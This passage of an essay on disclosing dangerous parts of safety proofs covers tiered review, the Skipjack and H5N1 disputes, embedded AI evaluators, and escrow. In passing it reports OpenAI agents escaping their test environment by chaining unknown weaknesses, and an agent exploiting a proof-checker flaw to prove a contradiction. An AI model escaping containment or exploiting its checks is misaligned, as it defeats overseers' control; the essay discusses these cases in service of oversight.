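A lemma is an intermediate result on the way to the theorem. The theorem about the tank holds only if the heater stays within its limit, but a lemma may hold without that condition. For example, the formula for the temperature after *t* minutes is true for any constant *u*. An engineer could reasonably prove it in general and then apply it to inputs of at most 1. Anyone who finds it in the derivation can apply it to an input of 3.

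Failed proof attempts can leave counterexamples behind, and most of these are harmless. Suppose an engineer first tries the certificate *B* = *x*² − 2.25. The solver returns the point *x* = 1.5, *u* = 1, where *B* rises at a rate of 0.75. This refutes the certificate but doesn't show that the tank is unsafe, because the tank can pass 1.5 degrees without ever getting near 5. The counterexamples in *BarrierBench* are also of this kind.

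An attacker also learns little from hearing that engineers found no certificate. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* (2024) proves that, for one class of systems with disturbances, a system is safe over a finite time exactly when a suitable certificate exists. But engineers can fail to find a certificate that exists, so their failure doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

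A counterexample to safety itself is another matter. Suppose an earlier heater could deliver 3 degrees a minute. An attempt to prove that version safe would fail, and the software might return the reason: hold *u* at 3 for 3.6 minutes. That is a complete attack on every tank that still has the old heater. Kang and Kim note that a single bad run is enough to refute a safety claim, and that anyone can confirm it by carrying it out. (The symbols in their title are logicians' labels for claims about every case and claims that some case exists.)

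The record of failed attempts can therefore be more dangerous than the finished proof. Outsiders rarely need it for a derivation check, a statement audit or an artefact match, so an author can withhold it with little effect on their review.

### The design and the reports

The proof about the tank covers every controller that stays within the limit, so the factory can publish the whole proof and keep the controller's program secret. Few proofs allow this. Even here, someone still has to prove that the heater can't exceed its limit, and that proof has to describe the fuse or software that enforces it. Proofs about programs generally include the whole program, because the theorem is about that program. Anyone who reads such a design can learn how to build it and which part to remove to make it unsafe.

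Explanatory reports are easy to overlook because no checker uses them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. Tegmark and Omohundro, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, also want designers to model what an adversary can do and which surrounding conditions make the harm possible. A thorough report on the tank might explain that a jammed relay would deliver 3 degrees a minute and that nobody looks at the thermometer between midnight and six. A saboteur could use this without knowing any mathematics. But a report is easier to edit than a proof, because its author can remove the details about the relay and the unwatched hours and still explain why the limit is 1 degree a minute.

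### Four hard cases

Deciding what to do is harder when outsiders need the dangerous document for one of their checks. Sometimes only the derivation is dangerous. Suppose a locksmith proves that nobody can pick her new lock, and one of her lemmas shows how to open every lock of the previous model. The theorem mentions only the new lock, so everyone can read the statement and judge it. But outsiders can't repeat the derivation check, and they lose the chance, which Paulson values, to spot a wrong definition from an odd turn in the argument. This is the mildest case, because the check they can't do is the mechanical one, and the locksmith may be able to find another derivation that avoids the lemma.

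Outsiders can check less of a design when the dangerous knowledge is in its world model. For example, engineers need a model of the electricity grid to prove that no single fault can black out a region, and a model good enough for that proof would probably also show which pairs of faults could. If the engineers keep the model secret, outsiders can still read the promise that no single fault causes a blackout, but they can't tell what counts as a fault or whether the model includes last year's new power station.

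In other products the design is the dangerous part. A manufacturer might prove that its drone never leaves an agreed area. The specification is just a boundary on a map, but anyone who has the design can build the drone without the part that keeps it inside. If the manufacturer hides the design, people can still judge whether the area and the assumptions about wind are sensible, but they can't tell whether the drone being flown matches the design in the proof.

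If the specification is dangerous, outsiders can't even find out exactly what the proof promises. The screening of DNA orders is the clearest example.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many companies that make DNA to order screen the orders to avoid supplying the makings of a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues give such screening as an example of guaranteed safe AI. The specification is that the system rejects sequences people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accepts beneficial ones. The world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease. For each order, an AI system would verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

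The specification is harmless as a single English sentence, but no checker could apply it in that form. A formal version has to define which sequences are dangerous, so it amounts to a list of them or a procedure for recognising them that somebody could also use to look for new ones. The world model is more dangerous still, because it would describe what makes those sequences harmful. A proof that the screen never lets a harmful sequence through would depend on both documents, and hardly anyone should read either of them.

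The example is only a sketch, but people who build screening systems without proofs already have to decide how much to publish. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, which checks each order for short pieces of controlled sequences and for variants that probably still function. Its developers keep the criteria secret because a customer who knew them could disguise a dangerous order. They tested the system on 67 million nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China, and report very few false alarms. Outsiders can count false alarms without seeing the list of sequences the system searches for, but they would need to see the list to judge what is missing from it.

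Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, made the opposite choice for their Common Mechanism, a free screening program with open code and, at least initially, open databases. They acknowledge that malicious people could try to design sequences that evade it, but answer that it recognises many variants and that outsiders can test and improve it. The initial database of hazards draws only on sources that were already public, so releasing it adds little to what an attacker could find. It also covers only listed pathogens and toxins, which they say are a fraction of what people could misuse. The open specification is therefore safe to publish largely because it omits much of what a complete one would contain.

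SecureDNA might eventually become more secretive. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, its developers consider adding hazards that are not yet publicly known to be credible. Only the researcher who reported such a hazard and one approved curator would know what it was. The statement audit of that entry would then depend on a single person.

### The case for restriction

The general argument for withholding a document has three premises:

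1. Its content would help attackers.
2. Restricting it keeps the content from them.
3. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm that comes from losing outside scrutiny.

The content could help an attacker, who needs only one bad run and can use a good model to avoid searching for it. But lack of knowledge is often not the main obstacle. Someone who knows that an input of 2.5 is the threshold still has to get access to the heater, and a capable attacker may get in without reading anything. OpenAI's agents had no safety proof to study when they combined several previously unknown weaknesses to escape from their test environment. Others may also discover the same content independently. The premise therefore has to be about what a document adds to what attackers already know or can easily work out. The measured constants of a particular plant may add a lot, while a certificate usually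 adds little.

Restriction must then work for as long as the content is dangerous, and a single leak defeats it. It also works worst against some of the most capable attackers. Baum and colleagues assume that states can make any DNA they want, so their system is meant to stop the capability from spreading further.

A machine can't enforce a specification without some access to it. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers that refuse to operate without a proof of safety. If each machine contained the specification, everyone who bought one would own a copy. Baum and colleagues consider screening on the device insecure and keep their list of dangerous DNA sequences in scrambled form in a remote database. They split the key among several servers, so that no single server holds it, and limit the rate of queries, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by asking about every possible piece of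 DNA. This works well when machines only have to consult the list, but it doesn't help an auditor, who can't judge whether a scrambled list is correct.

The comparison with lost scrutiny is the weakest part of the argument. If an attack and an accident would do equal damage, secrecy is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than it raises the chance of an accident from an undetected mistake. An author can't easily estimate how many mistakes outsiders would have found, because the only reliable way to find out is to let them look. Past results, such as the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems, are not reassuring. Kang and Kim report that adversarial testing with AI has since exposed three further soundness problems in Lean's public kernel, and that an OpenAI agent used one to prove a contradiction in two different ways.

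Secrecy also reduces trust, and people may not use a safety measure they distrust. The United States funded several screening tools and databases with close ties to its defence and intelligence agencies. Wheeler and colleagues write that the closed development made it difficult for people in other countries to benefit from these tools or fully trust them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that democratic oversight is impossible if developers specify and evaluate important AI systems in secret. They count the public's ability to challenge a developer's assumptions among the main benefits of guaranteed safe AI, but the secrecy required for their own DNA example would remove much of that benefit.

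Authors often decide whether their own proofs are too dangerous to publish, which also creates a conflict of interest because publication could expose embarrassing mistakes. A dishonest author can hide a bad world model by giving the same reason an honest author gives for hiding a dangerous one. The argument for restriction can still justify keeping a grid model or a list of sequences from the public, but not keeping them from everyone who might find a fault or letting the author decide alone.

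## Trusted reviewers and tiered or classified review

An author who can't publish a dangerous document can still show it to a few trusted reviewers, third parties who read it and report a verdict to those who may not see it. In tiered review, the author divides the material by how dangerous it is and decides which class of reader may see each part. Governments do this when they classify documents by the level of security clearance needed to read them, though officials usually also have to show that they need a document for their work.

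These arrangements are easy to set up and need no new mathematics. But everyone except the reviewers has to take someone's word for the result, and how far they can trust it depends on who the reviewers are and what they could see.

### Dividing a file into tiers

The file on the heated tank might divide like this:

| Readers | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The promise that the temperature stays within 3 degrees of its setting, the range of starting temperatures, and the certificate *x*² − 9 | Two of the certificate's three conditions, and whether 3 degrees is strict enough |
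| Engineers who sign a confidentiality agreement | All of that, plus the world model with the cooling rate and the heater's limit | The whole derivation, and whether the model is realistic |
| Two or three inspectors | Everything, including the wiring of the fuse, the failed proofs and the report on the unwatched hours | Whether the real tank matches the one in the proof |

Members of the public can check everything except the condition that the certificate falls at the boundary, because that depends on how fast the tank heats and cools.

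Tiered review can also miss mistakes that are visible only when documents from different tiers are compared. Suppose the fuse is too large and cuts off the heater at 3 degrees a minute instead of 1. The engineers read "at most 1" in the world model and find it reasonable. An electrician who sees only the wiring diagram finds a correctly installed 30-amp fuse and has no reason to object. Only someone who reads both documents can notice that the proof assumes a lower limit than the fuse enforces. Tiers therefore reduce the number of people whom the author must trust with the whole file, but at least one person still has to read all of it.

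### What gives a verdict weight

People who accept a reviewer's verdict rely on the reviewer instead of the author. This is an improvement only if the reviewer could have found a fault and would have reported it.

To find a fault, a reviewer needs access to everything the conclusion depends on. An author who hands over only the "relevant" documents has already made some of the judgements the reviewer is supposed to check. The reviewer also needs the skills for each kind of check, and should run the checkers on a computer the author doesn't control. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, lists what evaluators need, including expertise in how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want.

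Anthropic also asks that reviewers be independent, which it interprets as ruling out equity in the company under review. Reviewers can have subtler reasons to be lenient, such as hoping to be hired again or being old friends of the designers.

The right to publish an unfavourable verdict matters because an author who can suppress bad verdicts can keep hiring reviewers until one approves the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof contains a flaw and that each reviewer independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. An author who hires one reviewer gets a false approval 10 per cent of the time. If the author can suppress a bad verdict and try again, the chance of getting at least one approval rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, with up to three reviewers, and to about 65 per cent with up to ten. When a reviewer does approve, the public sees one favourable report from a competent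 person, however many others rejected the proof. To prevent this, the author can name the reviewers before they start and agree that the reviewers will publish their verdicts, whatever they are.

Finally, reviewers should state precisely what they checked. The VIPER dispute showed that "the proof is valid" is not enough. A more useful verdict on the tank would identify the version of the file and report, for example, that two checkers accepted the derivation, all three reviewers read the world model, one of them thinks the cooling rate is too optimistic, and nobody inspected the heater. This would give a saboteur almost nothing useful. The verdict should also be dated, in case someone later finds a bug in the checkers.

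### Why more reviewers may not help

Hiring several reviewers seems to compensate for the weaknesses of any one of them. If each of three reviewers independently misses a flaw with probability 0.1, all three miss it with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

But reviewers may also share a blind spot. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there is a probability of 0.02 that the flaw is of a kind none of them would think to look for. Otherwise each misses it with probability 0.1, as before. The chance that all three miss it is then

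0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ = 0.02098,

or about 2.1 per cent, which is 21 times as high as the calculation without a blind spot suggests. Ten reviewers would bring it down only to 2.0 per cent. Halving the probability of a shared blind spot would bring it to 1.1 per cent with the original three. After the first few reviewers, it is therefore much better to look for a different kind of person than to add another of the same kind.

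Secret review makes it difficult to get independent checks. The reviewers often come from the small group of people who already hold a clearance, they have read the same textbooks, and they learn about the design from the same briefing by its designers. Checks that draw on a common source can share errors, as happened on a small scale when the lean4lean checker had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its author had adapted the kernel's code. Publication also brings in readers whom nobody would have thought to invite.

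### The Skipjack review

In April 1993 the US government announced an encryption chip for telephones and similar equipment. The chip, which became known as Clipper, was meant to protect conversations from everyone except officials with legal authority to listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a later account by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, explains that two chips had to exchange a block of data, called the law enforcement access field, before they could communicate. The block contained the key to the conversation, encrypted with another key that the government held. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret.

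Many people would hesitate to trust a secret cipher designed by an agency that intercepts communications. The President therefore promised that respected experts from outside the government would examine it and report publicly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited reviewers, and five accepted. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) describe their work in some detail in *SKIPJACK Review*.

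Skipjack's designer described the whole algorithm to the reviewers and explained the reason for each feature. They found the NSA's staff forthcoming. They met for three days in June, worked separately for about a month, met again for three days in July, and reported on 28 July. Dorothy Denning ran statistical tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, whose staff helped with the programming. The group checked whether the cipher's output looked random, tried two keys that might have been weak, and studied whether small changes to a message produced patterns an attacker could exploit.

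The reviewers were less independent than the promise suggested. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. David Maher worked for AT&T and was then putting the chip into one of the company's telephone security devices. Brickell and colleagues mentioned both facts, so readers could take them into account.

Their two main conclusions deserve different amounts of trust. One was that for another 30 to 40 years, nobody would be able to break Skipjack by trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so it had 2²⁴ times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for an attack on Skipjack to become as cheap as an attack on DES was in 1993. Anyone who knows the two key lengths can repeat this calculation and dispute the assumption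 about costs.

The other conclusion was that there was no significant risk of a shortcut, a method much faster than trying every key. Outsiders could not check this at all, and the reviewers largely could not either. They wrote that a full evaluation would take many man-years, so they "concentrated on reviewing NSA's design and evaluation process" and added some tests of their own. The NSA told them that dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year, and the head of the evaluation team said he believed there was no shortcut. The public was therefore relying partly on the reviewers' own work and partly on their impression of the NSA's work.

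The reviewers also concluded that the cipher would remain strong even if an attacker knew how it worked, but the government had other reasons to keep it secret. Publishing the algorithm would have revealed classified design techniques and let anyone build devices that worked with Clipper telephones without giving the government access. The drone in the earlier example posed the same difficulty.

Brickell and colleagues left the rest of the system, including how the government would store its keys, to a later report. In 1994, Blaze's *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* showed that users could defeat the access field in that wider system and still use the encryption. The government did not release Skipjack until four years later, so keeping the cipher secret had not protected the access field, though that was partly the purpose of the secrecy.

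NIST (1994) replied that defeating the access field took substantial time and trouble, that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" the possibility, and that the system met its basic objective. This may have been a reasonable engineering decision, but it relied on an assumption about how much effort users would make. A statement audit should make such assumptions explicit, and this one became a public issue only through the work of an uninvited outsider.

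The government published Skipjack on 24 June 1998. A day later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) circulated *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, their first findings after several hours of analysis. Within another week they had an attack on a slightly altered version of the cipher, described in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Skipjack encrypts a block of text with 320 XOR operations, each combining two strings of bits, and the altered version left out three. The attack needed about a million steps and 512 messages of the attacker's choice. The conference version of this work, *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999), concludes that Skipjack lacks "a conservative design with a large margin of safety."

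Nobody had broken Skipjack itself, so the reviewers' verdict still stood. They had also worked with the techniques of 1993, while Biham and colleagues could draw on five more years of published research. Even so, a customer would want to know that removing three of a cipher's 320 operations makes it easy to break, and "no significant risk" doesn't convey that. Perhaps the NSA knew how narrow the margin was and had good reasons to accept it, but outsiders can't tell.

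### The H5N1 papers

The Skipjack reviewers only had to report a verdict. Tiered review becomes harder when many people without access need the dangerous details for their own work, as they did in the bird flu dispute that began in 2011.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. Two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use in place of humans. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, whether the journals should publish them.

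The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. In December 2011 the government announced the board's advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board's members were unanimous and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The government also said it was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

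The board recalled in *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) that the journals' editors had agreed to consider these cuts only if such an access system existed. Nobody managed to build one, but a small group was able to review the secret material for two days. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read both the full and the shortened papers under tight security.

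A permanent worldwide readership would have been harder to arrange. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, which organisation would control access, how to send the details securely, and how to keep them confidential once dozens of people had read them. The arrangements also had to comply with the laws of many countries. Participants pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details. The group agreed that the health benefits were too urgent to wait for such a system, and that publishing shortened papers was not viable in this case.

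The board met again on 29 and 30 March and changed its advice. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. Both papers appeared in the following months.

Members asked about an access system, and officials said they had not yet found one, but the board also had other reasons for the reversal. The revised papers clarified important points, and the majority no longer thought that they described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that the data would help health agencies monitor the virus. The majority also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding information that could protect them. The lack of an access system mattered mainly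 because, without one, the board could only publish the details or keep them from nearly everyone. In November 2012 NSABB still described the options as "binary".

The six dissenters had read the same paper as the majority, but they believed that it would help someone misuse the research in the near future and that its benefits for monitoring were doubtful. More access or expertise would probably not have settled the disagreement, because, as the board later acknowledged, such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". The board published the vote and the minority's reasons, so outsiders could see how uncertain the experts were. If it had announced only its approval, the 12–6 vote would have looked the same as the unanimous one. Reviewers of a safety proof make similar judgements when they ask whether a world model is realistic, and they should report a split in the same way.

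A safety proof may be easier to handle than the H5N1 papers in one respect. Influenza laboratories wanted to know the mutations so they could look for them, but most people who live near a hazardous plant only need to know whether the proof is sound, and a small panel can tell them. The access problem remains for people who have to act on the proof's contents, such as maintenance crews, emergency services and regulators across the border.

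### Peer review between nuclear weapons laboratories

Some organisations have relied on secret review for decades, including the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia supplies the non-nuclear parts. During the Cold War, the laboratories could settle many arguments about a warhead by testing it. The National Academies report *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes a nuclear test as "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. After a testing moratorium began in 1992, the laboratories had to depend much more on experts who examined each other's work.

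The committee behind the study found that these reviews were mostly "healthy and robust". Los Alamos and Livermore compete, use their own designers and methods, and scrutinise each other's calculations in detail. The committee especially valued having independent teams take different approaches to the same problem, which is partly why it recommended that both laboratories keep their own design capability. Rivalry gives reviewers a motive to find mistakes and makes it less likely that both laboratories will miss the same one.

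Using a second laboratory as a reviewer is also expensive. The government pays for two complete sets of weapons designers, but few teams that write safety proofs could afford a second laboratory to challenge their work. A cheaper version would be for a separate team to build its own world model of the plant without seeing the original, and then compare the two.

The National Academies found that, except for major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when a review was necessary, who should take part or what should happen to its findings. Sandia had good guidance but used fewer outside experts than the guidance called for. The National Academies also found that, in a design study for a replacement warhead, experts from the competing laboratories had no chance to criticise each other's ideas before the teams formally presented their designs. This reduced the study's value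 and left deep resentment. The experts had the necessary clearances and knowledge, and lacked only a rule that gave them a chance to object in time.

The supply of reviewers was also shrinking. The committee warned that in about a decade, no laboratory staff would have hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons. A secret field has to train its own reviewers because it can't draw on competent critics from universities around the world, as an open field can. It therefore loses its reviewers when it stops training designers.

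The laboratories show that experts can criticise each other seriously in secret. The committee judged the quality of the process favourably, but its conclusions include no estimate of how many flaws the reviewers miss, and there has been no direct way to find out since testing ended. People outside the system also receive very little information. An American official can ask for the reviewers' reasons, but a foreign government that wants to know whether the warheads could explode by accident has to take the answer on trust.

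### Outside reviewers at AI companies

AI companies are now working out similar arrangements, and much of the negotiation is public. The evaluators they have admitted study AI models, training records and the companies' own tests, not safety proofs. But Anthropic gives familiar reasons for not publishing everything: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

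Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that this is too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model that employees use. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

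In September 2026 Anthropic promised such access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. METR has the highest tier, and six of its employees have Anthropic computers and office space. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. In the middle tier, evaluators will see more than SecureBio does and will be able to publish without approval.

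OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo has six people at the company for four months, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives details of their access. The terms for three of the reviewers show how much such arrangements can differ:

| Reviewer | What it may see | What it may not see | What it may publish |
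|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as the company's own risk assessment teams do | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions that Anthropic can require |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow investigation, currently the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Material beyond the first tier | Only what Anthropic approves |
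| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, data and training results that bear on agreed claims, and unfinished versions of models | Anything OpenAI withholds for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property | Its own conclusions, with limits on the supporting evidence |

METR's terms come closest to those a reviewer needs to give a verdict. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Readers at least learn that the reviewer and the company disagree about whether the missing passage matters. SecureBio has much less freedom, although it is reviewing the subject where independent criticism may be most valuable. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

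In its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI promises not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. This is hard to enforce, since the same data may be both unfavourable and proprietary, and Apollo can't read it to find out why it was withheld. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". This reveals almost none of a company's secrets, and without it readers can't tell whether a reviewer found no problems or never saw the places where problems might be.

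The other assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He is right, given the limits on Apollo's access.

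Reviewers with a narrow task can still reach a useful verdict if they know exactly what they are judging. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them and report publicly. Like a safety proof, this approach requires an explicit claim. A written claim such as "our monitoring covers every internal use of this model" gives evaluators something definite to test, and makes it harder to present a review of that one claim as approval of the whole company.

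The companies also choose their reviewers, so they keep much of the power that the reviewers' right to publish is supposed to limit. Earlier in October, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That is the better rule, because outsiders who can't see the evidence have little to rely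 on except the reviewer's independence.

So far these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers committed to independent outside auditors in an accord at the White House in September, but they still have considerable control over what the auditors examine. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety documents but not to hire an outside auditor. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, by allowing the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models and to request access on their behalf, so a company under investigation does not choose its examiners.

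## Proof escrow and structured access

Even well-chosen outside examiners can vouch only for the file they saw. If the author keeps the only copy, he can edit it after they leave, lose it, or refuse to allow another check when somebody finds a bug in the checker. Proof escrow guards against this. The author deposits the proof with a third party, who may release it only under agreed conditions. Structured access lets outsiders run agreed checks on material that they can't copy or take away.

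### Fixing a document without revealing it

An author can start by publishing a commitment, a short value that fixes a secret document without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same one. The author proceeds as follows:

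1. She picks a long random number *r*.
2. She computes the hash H(proof, *r*) and publishes it with a date somewhere she can't alter it later, such as a newspaper.
3. When the time comes, she gives the proof and *r* to the people entitled to see them.
4. They compute the hash themselves and compare it with the published one. If the two agree, this is the proof she had on that date.

The random number *r* matters when an outsider could guess what is missing. Suppose a rival has the whole file on the heated tank except the heater's limit, which he knows to be a number between 0 and 10 with one decimal place. Without *r*, he could try all 101 values, hash each version of the file and see which hash matches the published string. The SecureDNA paper, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, gives the same reason for not relying on plain hashes of short pieces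 of DNA. If *r* is hashed with the file, the rival would also have to guess *r*, which is far too long to guess.

A matching hash shows that the document existed when the hash was recorded and has not changed since. It doesn't show that the proof is valid, because any file can be hashed. An author could also commit to ten different world models and, after an accident, reveal only the one that allowed for what happened. A public register that accepts one commitment per design would make this harder.

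Commitments take almost no effort to make, and they make reviewers' verdicts more useful. If three reviewers each print the same commitment in their reports, readers know that all three saw the same file. The author also can't secretly replace the proof with a repaired one after the review.

### Splitting the key

A commitment doesn't stop the author from losing the proof or refusing to reveal it. To guard against both, she needs to deposit a copy, which she can encrypt so that the people storing it can't read it. Somebody other than the author must hold the key, and a single holder could lose it, sell it or give in to pressure. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of splitting a key among several holders so that, for example, any three of five can recover it.

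The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. In a toy version, all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11, and the key is 7. The author picks two more numbers at random, say 1 and 1, and forms

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 1·*x* + 1·*x*².

Holder number *x* receives *f*(*x*), so the five holders get 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4. Any three of them can work out the curve and find the key, which is its value at *x* = 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would compute *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 27 − 6 + 8 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, so the key is 7.

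Two holders learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2 know only that the curve equals 9 at *x* = 1 and 2 at *x* = 2. If the key were 0, the curve 6*x* + 3*x*² would fit, and exactly one curve fits for each of the other ten possible keys. All eleven keys are therefore still equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down.

If three of the five holders lose their shares, the remaining two shares are not enough to open the deposit, and the proof is lost unless the author has another copy.

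In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic society of cryptographers, held an online election whose result could be decrypted only by three trustees acting together. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association had to annul the election and hold it again, this time allowing any two of the three trustees to decrypt the result. According to Heise's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently worried much more about collusion between trustees than about locking themselves out. The new rule protects against the loss of one key, but it lets two trustees collude without the third.

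Adding holders reduces both risks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing his share and a 5 per cent chance of letting a thief copy it:

| Shares needed | Chance that nobody can open the deposit | Chance that a thief can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures are too optimistic if all five holders work for the same government or keep their shares with the same cloud provider. A deposit may also have to last for decades, which gives thieves time to collect shares one by one. SecureDNA, which splits a key in the same way, regularly replaces all the shares without changing the key. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so a thief has to steal enough shares between two replacements.

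### Release conditions

Businesses have long used escrow for software. A company that depends on a program needs the source code, the version programmers can read and edit, in case the vendor goes bankrupt and can no longer repair it. The vendor doesn't want to hand over its most valuable property, so it deposits the code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the vendor closes down or stops maintaining the program. Careful customers also pay the agent to confirm that the deposit is complete and produces the program they use, because otherwise they would discover a useless deposit only when they needed it.

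Source-code escrow has two features that suit safety proofs. The agent releases the code to a particular customer rather than the public, and the conditions for release are events an outsider can observe, such as a bankruptcy. A condition like "when publication is safe" is much worse, because the agent would have to make the judgement that people disagree about.

The parties might agree to release a safety proof after a fixed date, an accident, a court order, or the discovery of a bug in the checker that accepted the proof. They can also choose a different recipient for each event. After an accident, investigators might receive everything, while a checker bug might only require the agent to run a corrected checker and announce the result.

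Key splitting doesn't enforce any of these conditions. Three holders can open the deposit whenever they like, or refuse to open it when the conditions are met. The author and the public therefore need a contract or law that binds the holders, and holders who have different reasons to obey it.

### Hazards that do not fade

Embargoes work well for temporary dangers. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell only its maker, then publish after users have installed a patch, when the details are much less useful to attackers. But a patch cannot change the physics of a heated tank or the biology of a virus. If a proof contains a lasting hazard, the author must either release it while it is still dangerous or extend the embargo forever, in which case escrow seems to add only paperwork to keeping the proof secret.

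Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a case with both kinds of danger. In late 2023, the company's researchers found in computer studies that AI protein-design tools could design altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as ricin, that evaded DNA companies' screening software. The researchers spent ten months working confidentially with outside partners on methods for testing and patching the software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, once the patches were in wide use.

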